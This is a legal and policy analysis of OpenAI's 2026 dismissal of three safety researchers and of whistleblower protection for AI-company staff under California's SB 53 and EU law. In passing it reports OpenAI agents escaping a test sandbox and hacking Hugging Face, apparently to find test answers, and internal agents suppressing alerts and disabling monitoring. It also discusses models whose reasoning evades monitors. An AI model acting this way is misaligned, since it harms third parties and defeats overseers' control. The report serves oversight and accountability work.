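Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. They deny this and say OpenAI dismissed them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers. No court has ruled on the dispute.

The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In summer 2026, some people at AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal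 for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal.

Balesni says he discussed this proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorized him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it with him.

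Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR while it investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. METR contracted Greenblatt to help analyze the logs. Korbak says the two communicated through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff saw that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

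OpenAI has given only general reasons for firing the three safety researchers. It first said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", in a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a blog post critical of the company. On 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders published a longer note, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, that the decisions had nothing to do with safety concerns, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising such concerns. OpenAI also told NPR, in a statement that appears in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that all three had violated its policies more than once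 and that the problem was not limited to their work with an outside evaluator.

The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he was told on his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations.

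OpenAI gave Wang a different reason: she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the access itself was not the problem, but the public statements do not make clear what was.

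On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They denied being the source of the leak and said they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors. They also asked it to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, let its researchers talk openly with the wider safety community, and set clear rules on how staff may work with outside organizations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

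Most of the published commentary has sided with the researchers. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch (2026) accused OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then dismissing people for allegedly doing so. This was an opinion piece by advocates who help AI whistleblowers and had no inside account of OpenAI's investigation. A company may have legal reasons not to discuss former employees publicly, so its silence is weak evidence for either side.

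OpenAI is also not unusual in wanting to keep its model designs from outside evaluators. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic, which had just given METR staff "employee-like access", told its employees not to share model architectures with them because of the risk of leaks.

### Would SB 53 protect the three researchers?

Based on public information, they would struggle to show that OpenAI dismissed them for a protected report, even if everything they say about their conduct is true.

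Balesni, Korbak and Wang could probably show that they were covered employees if California law governed their contracts. All three worked on teams concerned with safety and with making models follow human intentions. Balesni and Korbak helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack another company, which sounds very much like assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. Less is known about Wang's duties, so she might have more trouble if a court read the definition narrowly.

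SB 53 would not protect the conversations with METR and Greenblatt, because outside evaluators are not on its list of recipients. If talking to METR was Korbak's job, as he says, dismissing him for it may have been unfair, but the conversations would still not be protected reports. The three would have to base a claim on what they told people inside OpenAI. Balesni's discussion with a senior executive could qualify if the executive had authority over him. Korbak says he raised concerns internally that METR would not get enough access, and all three say they warned colleagues about the new model designs.

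OpenAI might argue that raising such concerns is part of a safety researcher's job. This would not defeat a claim under section 1102.5, which protects reports of violations even when they are part of the employee's job. Section 1107.1 has no such provision, but it protects only people whose job is to deal with these risks, so a court that excluded everything they said in the course of their work would leave the section with little effect.

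The content of their statements is a bigger difficulty. Balesni circulated a proposal that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. This clearly bears on catastrophic risk, since such a model could be harder to stop from evading its developer's control. But the test under the Act is whether the company's activities "pose" a specific danger, and a court could easily see the proposal as a recommendation about what the industry should build in future.

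A more concrete warning would be much better evidence. If one of the three told a manager that OpenAI was already running a particular model without monitoring promised in its framework, that employee would be reporting a violation. No such message from them has become public.

It is also uncertain whether anything they said internally contributed to their dismissal. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. The sequence of events fits both his account and OpenAI's, because the leak investigation came between the warnings and the dismissals. The explanations that Korbak and Balesni say they heard may help the company. If OpenAI dismissed them for talking to outside safety organizations, SB 53 does not protect them. Their public complaint that OpenAI punished them for working with METR would therefore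 not win a case under section 1107.1.

If the researchers did get past this stage, OpenAI would have to show that it was highly probable it would have dismissed each of them over the handling of information alone. Its general statements would not be enough, and it would need to identify the information, the policy and the breach. OpenAI has said that it had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak says that disappearing messages are a basic security practice across Silicon Valley. If other employees used them and kept their jobs, OpenAI would have to give another reason. The messages may be gone, which would make it harder for either side to prove what the researchers shared.

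Wang might have the best answer to OpenAI's defense, because the company has said it did not object to the access she says it dismissed her for. But she would first have to prove that she made a protected report. Her best-known statement about safety is her signature on an open letter calling for slower AI development, and SB 53 does not protect open letters.

Several facts that could decide a case are still unknown:

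- what information OpenAI believes each of the three mishandled, and who received it;
- whether any of them reported a specific danger or a breach of OpenAI's framework, in writing or through the anonymous channel;
- whether any of them contacted the Attorney General or a federal authority before OpenAI dismissed them;
- whether the people who decided on the dismissals knew about the internal warnings;
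- what happened to the other employees whom the security team questioned.

The letter of 8 October cannot fill any of these gaps, because the three wrote it after OpenAI had already dismissed them.

A request for a temporary order would face a similar difficulty. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that his former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. A court would have to consider their fear of raising concerns, at least where SB 53 protects those concerns. Their fear of talking to third parties would probably not count, because the Act refers to a chilling effect on employees "asserting their rights under this section", and section 1107.1 gives them no right to talk to METR.

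### What has happened since?

As of mid-November 2026, the three do not appear to have sued OpenAI or settled with it. Congress and the state have both pressured the company, but neither has taken up their claim.

On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), they called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They also asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, why OpenAI could dismiss them for it, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They asked for a reply by 13 November, but a letter from individual members of Congress cannot force a company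 to answer, and it is not known whether OpenAI replied.

The lawmakers also repeated a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. If one of the three gave that warning, that person's retaliation claim would be much stronger, especially if OpenAI's framework had promised such monitoring.

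On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for public nuisance and breach of the state's unfair competition law, but not for retaliation. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office accused the company of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The researchers would have to bring a retaliation claim themselves, and the million-dollar penalties that Bonta can seek under SB 53 do not cover retaliation.

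Bonta's investigation could still matter to the three researchers. It began in September, and his office served a subpoena on OpenAI later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The investigation was therefore open when OpenAI dismissed them. Section 1102.5 protects employees who give a public body information about a violation, and also forbids a company from dismissing someone because it believes they may do so. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI had this motive. If evidence of it emerged, the researchers would not need to rely on their conversations with METR or on the wording of a proposal about model design.

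### Other disputed dismissals

Wang wrote that she and her colleagues were not the first people to leave OpenAI "under suspicious circumstances". The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the company had dismissed a vice-president who led its product policy team the month before. The vice-president had opposed OpenAI's plan to allow erotic content in ChatGPT and had told colleagues she doubted its safeguards for children. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation false.

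SB 53 would probably not have helped her, whichever account is right, because harm to children from sexual content is not one of the catastrophic risks in the Act. She would have needed to show that she reported a violation of some other law, which would bring her under section 1102.5.

Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports on a dispute that a former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has taken to a California state court. He alleges that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks of its chatbot, Grok. Bias, like erotic content, is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so he too would need another law to protect his reports of bias.

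## What does EU whistleblower law protect since August 2026?

The EU covers whistleblowers at AI companies under its general whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), rather than a separate one. The Directive sets minimum standards for protecting people who report breaches of EU law. Each member state must put these standards into its own law and can go beyond them. If a company in Paris dismisses a safety researcher for making a report, she sues under French law, which should give her at least as much protection as the Directive requires.

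### How the AI Act came under the Directive

The Directive covers only certain areas of EU law, such as product safety, transport and financial services, and an annex lists many of the laws concerned. Lawmakers have since amended the Directive to cover other laws, including the rules on crypto-assets. For the AI Act, they instead put a one-sentence clause in the Act itself. Under Article 87, the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them (text reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*).

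Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026, when the AI Act became generally applicable. The duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models had begun a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. During that year, an employee who reported a model provider for breaking the Act could not count on protection. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes a November 2025 statement in which the European Commission warned potential whistleblowers that they had "no legal protection against retaliation" if they broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the Act.

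That warning may have been too broad. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, notes that some reports about product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security already qualified under the Directive. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which helps insiders at AI companies find legal and other support, argued in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the AI Act is itself a product safety law, so the Directive covered it from the start. Someone who lost a job over a report made before August 2026 would still have to persuade a court of this.

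In July 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the AI Act through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. Most duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, now begin in December 2027 or August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) did not change Article 87 or the date it took effect. The delay still limits what people can report, because a company does not breach a duty that has not begun. The delay makes little difference to staff at frontier AI companies, since the Omnibus did not postpone model providers' duties.

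### Have member states adapted their laws?

In a guide to the AI Act on the Future of Life Institute's website, Koivula and Koch wrote that every member state had adopted a law to implement the Directive by July 2025, but that none had yet added the AI Act to its law. Ireland, where several American AI companies have their European offices, had not designated an authority to receive reports about AI. In 2024, the European Commission also reported that several countries needed to improve their laws, including the range of breaches they covered and the protection they gave against retaliation. Some countries may have made these changes since.

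The delay could matter in court because a directive binds governments, and an employee generally cannot enforce it against a private company if her country has failed to implement it. If her national law lists the EU laws it covers and omits the AI Act, the company can argue that she has no protection.

Her best answer is probably that Article 87 extends the existing national protection to reports about the AI Act because it is part of a regulation, which applies in every member state without a national law. The company could respond that Article 87 only refers to the Directive, which still needs a national law to take effect. Until a court decides, an employee would be wise to ask a local lawyer before she reports.

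### Who can report, and what can they report?

The Directive protects people who learned about a breach through their work, including:

- employees and self-employed people;
- shareholders, board members, volunteers and trainees;
- people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers;
- former staff, for what they learned in the job;
- job applicants, for what they learned during recruitment.

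EU whistleblower law has no equivalent of California's "covered employee", so an engineer who works on a company's chatbot app has the same right to report a skipped safety test as the researcher who designed the test.

The contract red-teamer in the earlier example would also be much better protected in the EU. She could qualify whether she was self-employed or on the staff of a testing firm. The Directive also treats ending a contract for services early as retaliation, and its protection can extend to the firm she works for. If the developer stopped using the firm because of her report, the developer would have to justify that decision.

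The law also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work, and a person who helps someone make a report in confidence. Koivula and Koch point out that this helper must be an individual, so an organisation that supports whistleblowers does not qualify.

A whistleblower needs "reasonable grounds to believe" that her information is true when she reports it and that it falls within the Directive's scope. As in California, she can be wrong and still be protected. She can report a reasonable suspicion, a breach that is very likely to happen, or an attempt to hide a breach. Member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information.

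The Directive's definition of a breach also includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without being unlawful. Suppose the AI Act requires a company to evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities, and the company tests a weaker version than the one it plans to release. Even if the Act could be read to allow this, an employee could still report it, because testing the wrong version defeats the purpose of the evaluation. It is unclear how broadly courts will apply this part of the definition to AI companies, but SB 53 has no similar provision.

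### Where can the report go?

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel that keeps the whistleblower's identity confidential. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days, have an impartial person or department follow it up, and give feedback within a further three months. Member states are supposed to encourage whistleblowers to try this channel first where it could work and the whistleblower sees no risk of retaliation, but whistleblowers can go straight to the authorities.

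Each member state designates the national authorities that receive reports made outside the company. These authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. The Directive lets each state decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. Someone who reports anonymously is still protected if their identity later comes out.

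A report to a relevant EU body, such as the AI Office, qualifies for protection under the same conditions as a report to a national authority. Before the AI Office opened its own channel, Koivula and Koch expected whistleblowers to get the strongest protection by reporting to national authorities, which could then pass the case on. The text of the Directive gives only limited support for this distinction.

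Outside evaluators are not on the list. If the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had worked in Dublin, the Directive would not have treated their private conversations with METR as protected reports either. But it could have protected them if they had taken information about a breach to the press.

### When can an employee go public?

This is one of the largest differences from California. The European Union protects someone who publishes information about a breach if any one of these conditions applies:

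1. she reported it to the authorities, whether or not she also told the company, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit;
2. she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for instance because the damage could be irreversible;
3. she has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation, or that they are unlikely to deal with the breach, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

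The Directive's first condition requires a report to the authorities, although Koivula and Koch write in their guide that an internal report alone is enough if the company fails to act. An employee who followed the guide and went to a newspaper after her internal complaint went unanswered could lose her protection, unless she met one of the other two conditions.

An employee who reports only to the AI Office may also be unprotected if they later go public. The first condition for protected public disclosure refers to external reporting, which the Directive defines as reporting to national authorities. A court might treat months of silence from the AI Office like silence from a national authority, since the Directive otherwise treats reports to EU bodies as equivalent. An employee who wants to keep the option of going public would be safer sending the report to a national authority too.

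The second condition could matter most for AI. If an employee believes her company is about to release a model that breaches the Act and could help someone start an epidemic, she has a good case that the damage would be irreversible. But she still needs information about a breach, so an open letter like "A Right to Warn", which objected to weak oversight across the industry, would probably not qualify. Koivula and Koch add that member states have implemented these conditions differently, often with restrictions that make going public a last resort.

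### What happens if the company retaliates?

In the earlier example, a company blamed missed deadlines when it dismissed a researcher three weeks after her report. In an EU court, she would have to establish that she made the report and lost her job. The court would then presume that the company dismissed her because of the report, and the company would have to prove that it had "duly justified grounds". In California, she would first have to prove that the report contributed to her dismissal.

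California is stricter with the company at the next step, where it requires clear and convincing evidence. The Directive leaves the employer's standard of proof to national law. If the researcher did miss the deadlines, and the case depended on whether the company would have dismissed her for that alone, she might do better in California.

The Directive counts many acts as retaliation, including a poor reference, a withheld promotion, an industry agreement not to hire someone, and damage to a person's reputation on social media. The last two seem especially relevant to AI safety researchers, who have few possible employers and whose disputes with employers often happen online. Member states must provide full compensation, access to temporary relief while a case continues, and penalties for companies that retaliate or try to stop people from reporting. But national law determines the details,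 so people who make the same report in different countries could receive very different compensation.

### Can a company rely on secrecy agreements?

Article 24 of the Directive rules out any waiver of these rights, including one in a condition of employment or an agreement to arbitrate future disputes. If OpenAI had asked departing staff in the EU to sign its 2024 non-disparagement agreement, they would still have had the right to report a breach of any law the Directive then covered.

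An employee does not break a duty of confidentiality if she has reasonable grounds to believe that revealing the breach required disclosing the information. The same defence applies if the company sues her for defamation, copyright infringement or disclosing trade secrets.

Suppose a researcher wants to report that her company skipped a cybersecurity evaluation. She could probably send the authority the evaluation plan and the messages in which managers agreed to drop it. If she also sent a full description of the model's architecture, the company could argue that it wasn't needed to understand the report and take action against her for disclosing it. Authorities that receive trade secrets may use or disclose them only as far as proper follow-up requires.

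The Directive protects a whistleblower from liability for obtaining the information she reports, unless she committed a separate crime to get it, such as breaking into a computer system. It also leaves in place the rules on classified information and lawyer-client communications, so an employee who learns about a problem through a company's classified defence work, or from its lawyers, has much less room to report it.

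### The AI Office's reporting tool

On 24 November 2025 the AI Office opened an online whistleblowing channel for people who work with AI companies. AIWI calls it the first in the world to specialise in AI. According to Koivula and Koch, the chairs of the groups that drafted the EU's Code of Practice had recommended something similar.

The tool is open to anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models, or of other AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Pingen mentions employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, they can write in any EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. They then use a secure inbox to follow the report's progress and answer questions without giving their names.

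According to Pingen, the AI Office has committed to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days and to tell the whistleblower within 14 working days whether it has the power to handle the case. It has also committed to give feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

By contrast, the ordinary complaints channel requires a name and contact details, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page. PPC Land found the same requirement in a third channel, for companies that build products on another company's model. An employee who picks the wrong form could therefore lose her anonymity.

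AIWI reports that three staff members receive all whistleblower reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with anyone else. It also says the AI Office volunteered to meet the confidentiality standards that the Directive sets for national authorities, which no EU-level body had done before. AIWI advised the AI Office on the channel's policies, so its praise is not fully independent, and it acknowledges that it cannot verify how the protections work in practice.

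The Directive also lets an authority break confidentiality and reveal a whistleblower's identity when an investigation or court case requires it, including to let the accused company defend itself. The authority normally has to warn the person first. Someone who reports anonymously avoids the risk of being named by the authority, though the company may still guess who wrote the report, as with California's anonymous channel.

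It is hard to tell whether people are using the tool, because the Commission's page gives no figures and the Commission does not seem to have published any elsewhere. The Directive requires member states to send the Commission annual statistics on reports to national authorities, where these statistics are available centrally, but this does not cover reports made directly to the AI Office.

### What does the Code of Practice ask of companies?

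The EU's Code of Practice for model providers also covers retaliation. Its safety and security chapter asks signatories to promote a healthy "risk culture", for example by telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy. Another example is not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks from the company's models, if the workers have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause.

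This is broader than the Directive because the worker can report a risk without identifying a breach. But the Code presents non-retaliation as an example of a good risk culture, and a dismissed employee cannot sue a company for failing to follow it. She could tell the AI Office, which might then doubt the company's other assurances. The Code is also voluntary, and PPC Land notes that Meta declined to sign it.

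### What about staff in California and London?

Most safety researchers at the leading AI companies work in California or London, outside the EU. The AI Act still applies to their employers because it covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A company can therefore break EU law through a decision made in San Francisco and seen only by people working under American contracts.

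These employees can use the AI Office's tool, but the Directive does not protect them from dismissal. AIWI compares the tool to the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which also accepts reports from abroad. It argues that confidentiality and expert staff are good reasons to use the tool anyway. This is reasonable advice for someone the company is unlikely to identify, but someone on a small team could be identified despite the confidentiality and would then have no protection from dismissal under the Directive.

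The two guides differ slightly on who counts as inside the EU. AIWI reads the law as protecting only people whose contracts fall under EU law. Koivula and Koch think either an EU contract or being based in the EU is enough. A researcher who moves from San Francisco to her company's Dublin office but keeps her California contract would be protected on their reading, but perhaps not on AIWI's.

California law may not protect a researcher who stays in the state and reports only to the AI Office. SB 53 does not cover reports to foreign regulators. Section 1102.5 covers reports to a government agency, but a court would have to decide whether this includes a foreign one, and her report would have to disclose a violation of American law as well as of the AI Act. She can reduce the risk by sending the same facts to California's Attorney General. AIWI says some American employees may also get protection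 through the SEC if their information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders, though this requires a separate procedure.

London staff have to rely on the United Kingdom's own whistleblower law. The UK left the EU before the deadline for implementing the Directive.

The companies' smaller European offices may be more useful than their size suggests, because the Directive protects people who report a breach in another organisation they have contact with through work. If an engineer in Dublin reads on the company's internal chat that colleagues in San Francisco skipped a required evaluation, she can report it to the AI Office with protection, even if a different company in the group employs her. The American company could respond by giving European staff less access to safety discussions.

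### What if the danger breaks no rule?

The AI Office's tool accepts some reports that the Directive does not protect. AIWI quotes the Commission as welcoming information on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". If an employee reports a danger that breaches no EU law, the AI Office promises her confidentiality, but the Directive does not forbid the company from dismissing her for reporting it.

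The AI Act's broad duties narrow this gap. Providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Many dangers that an employee might notice would also be breaches of these duties. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that the company inadequately protects such a model against intruders. In the EU, the security engineer in the earlier example would not have to predict any number of casualties, because inadequate cybersecurity is itself a breach.

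Her case is harder if the company assessed the risk and took some precautions that she thinks were too weak. She would then need reasonable grounds to believe that the law required more, and experts may disagree about what counts as enough.

The most serious gap concerns unreleased models. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, according to the copy of the Act in the Emerging Technology Observatory's AGORA archive. Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to write its own software, and a researcher finds that the model has been evading the company's monitoring. This may be one of the most dangerous things an AI model could do, yet the company may not have breached the Act. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive would protect a report about risks that come only from internal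 use.

In California, the same researcher could report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the company's framework even though the company had not released the model.

### How do the EU and California rules compare?

The EU rules are better than California's for contractors, employees outside safety teams and people who may need to go public. California's are better for safety staff who want to warn about an unreleased model, and most of those staff work in California.

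| | EU Directive | California: SB 53 and section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Anyone who learned of a breach through work, including contractors and job applicants | Employees only |
| About what | A breach of the AI Act, or conduct that defeats the purpose of its rules | A violation of law; for covered employees, also a specific danger from a catastrophic risk |
| To which authorities | National authorities and relevant EU bodies, including the AI Office | The Attorney General or a federal authority; for violations of law, any government agency |
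| To the public | Protected under certain conditions | Not protected |
| Internal channel | Companies with at least 50 workers; open to all their workers; national law decides on anonymity | Large frontier developers; open to covered employees; must allow anonymous reports |
| What the employee must prove about a dismissal | That she made the report and lost her job | That the report contributed to the dismissal |
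| What the company must then prove | That it had duly justified grounds | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway |
| Whose jobs are protected | People whose working relationship falls under EU law | Employees whose contracts fall under California law |

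## Which gaps between filed and actual safety methods can employees report?

California and the EU mainly protect people who report a breach. An employee who notices a gap between filed and actual methods therefore has to ask whether the company had a duty to do what it described. In California, the company sets much of that duty itself when it writes its framework.

Disclosure gaps fall into six kinds:

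1. a false statement, where the company describes a safety method it does not use;
2. a broken commitment, where the company promised something in its framework and does not do it;
3. a later change, where the description was accurate when the company filed it but the practice has since changed;
4. an unreported incident;
5. a general description, which is true but so loosely worded that several quite different practices would fit it;
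6. an omission, where the company leaves out an important fact that no rule requires it to include.

A company can both break a commitment and make a false statement, for example by skipping a promised test and then writing in its system card that it followed its framework.

The table gives the usual answer for each kind. The EU column applies if EU law governs the person's job and the model is already on the EU market.

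| Gap | Would the filing show it? | Who would know? | Does it breach a duty? | Protected in California? | Protected in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | No | Staff who use the method, if they have read the filing | California: yes, if material and not made reasonably and in good faith. EU: if it breaches the AI Act or hides a breach | Yes, any employee | Yes, if linked to a breach of the AI Act |
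| Broken commitment | Sometimes, if a later filing contradicts it | The team assigned the task; release staff | California: yes. EU: if the company also falls short of the AI Act | Yes, any employee | Probably, if linked to a breach of the AI Act |
| Later change | Not until the company updates the filing | Staff who use the method | California: yes for a framework commitment, unclear for a model report. EU: as for a broken commitment | Any employee, if there is a breach | Probably, if linked to a breach of the AI Act |
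| Unreported incident | No | Security and monitoring staff | Yes, if it meets the legal definition and the deadline has passed | Any employee, if there is a breach | Yes, if the AI Act required a report |
| General description | No | Staff who use the method | California: usually not. EU: only if the practice itself is inadequate | Covered employees only, for a catastrophic danger | Only if the practice breaches the AI Act |
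| Omission | No | Often a few specialists | Usually not | Covered employees only, for a catastrophic danger | Only if the underlying conduct breaches the AI Act |

### False statements and broken commitments

In the text AGORA reproduces, SB 53's ban on false statements extends beyond filings, so a company could break it in a blog post or an interview. LawAI points out that, for the first time, employees can correct what their companies say about their safety frameworks, but only by reporting to the authorities.

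The ban's good-faith exception can make a false statement harder to report, because an engineer may know that a safeguard does not work without knowing whether the people who wrote the filing believed it did.

Broken commitments are simpler to report than false statements because the exception applies only to statements. A company that misses a test it promised to run has failed to comply with its framework, even if it honestly believes it ran them all. An employee therefore has a stronger case when reporting that the company did not run a test its framework requires than when reporting that it lied about its testing.

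To report a gap, an employee has to know both what the company filed and what it does. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) note in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that senior managers, board members and employees on other projects, like outsiders, may not know whether the company follows its framework.

False statements are probably hardest for employees to catch in confidential filings. Any employee can compare a published framework with their own work, but the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send to OES are confidential. An engineer who runs a monitoring system may never see how the company described it to the state, and the description may come from someone who has never looked at the system. The same problem could arise with model reports sent to the EU's AI Office.

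In the EU, a company that breaks a safety commitment does not automatically breach the AI Act. If the company has signed the Code of Practice, ignoring its safety framework weakens its evidence that it complies with the Act. But an employee who reports this still needs reasonable grounds to believe that the company breached the Act, defeated the purpose of its rules or tried to hide a breach.

### Practices that change after the filing

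Suppose a company commits in its framework to have two people approve any change to its monitoring system, and six months later it starts letting one person approve changes alone. If it doesn't update the framework, it has broken a commitment.

If the company also rewrites its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. SB 53 does not specify which version binds the company in the meantime. An employee who compares the company's practice with the published framework during that period may see a violation, even if the company considers the difference a change it does not have to announce yet. The employee probably still has reasonable cause to believe there is a violation, because the old version is the only one the public can read. If the company has not published the new version after 30 days, that is itself a violation.

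Unlike the framework, a transparency report describes a model at release. SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to correct the report if the developer later weakens a safeguard described there. The company could argue that its statement was true when made, while an employee could argue that leaving it on the website misleads readers. The outcome is hard to predict, so the employee would do better to look for the same safeguard in the framework.

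### Incidents that the company does not report

Companies often don't have to report alarming events to the state, though an employee who sees one may assume they do. Late changes to the bill narrowed some incident categories to events that actually cause harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good test case. According to *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with their usual safety filters turned off. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test. KQED concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this, because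 the law covers only incidents that cause injury or catastrophic harm and expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

OpenAI may still have had to report the incident if the models also deceived the company and this showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. A model's deception of its own developer is one category of incident that requires no injury. The exclusion applies only to this category, and only to evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, which is not the same as deceiving OpenAI. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the incident.

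A later disclosure may come closer to the definition of a critical safety incident. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. California cited this disclosure in its November lawsuit, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Whether it meets the definition would depend on whether the agents used deception and how much the risk increased. A monitoring engineer would know far more about both than someone reading the announcement.

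Another gap arises when a company reports an incident but leaves out what it learns later. SB 53 allows a developer to amend its initial report but does not require it to. An employee who knows the initial report understated the incident would probably have to argue that the report was already misleading when the company filed it.

### General descriptions and omissions

SB 53 lets a company choose how specific its safety commitments are. If the company commits only to "appropriate monitoring", an employee who thinks the monitoring is poor may have no violation to report.

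Omissions cause the same difficulty. A large developer's summaries to OES cover only the assessments it has made, so a developer that makes few has little to summarize. It also does not have to volunteer how often its agents have nearly escaped a test environment without hurting anyone.

In these cases, only covered employees in California are protected, and only when they report a catastrophic danger. So a company that writes its framework loosely reduces what outsiders can learn and what its staff can safely tell the authorities.

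Loose wording does less damage in the EU, because a company can't remove its duties under the AI Act by promising very little.

California employees may have one other way to report a problem that does not break the framework. Section 1102.5 protects reports about violations of any law. The Los Angeles Times reports that the November lawsuit against OpenAI, which the company disputes, relies on a general law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. This route would be risky to rely on for now, but if a court agrees that testing dangerous models without enough safeguards breaks that law, an engineer who reports similar conduct could claim to be reporting a violation, however vague the framework is.

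### How specific are the companies' frameworks?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded twelve frameworks for SaferAI, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16%, and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the companies' best provisions on each criterion would have scored 54%.

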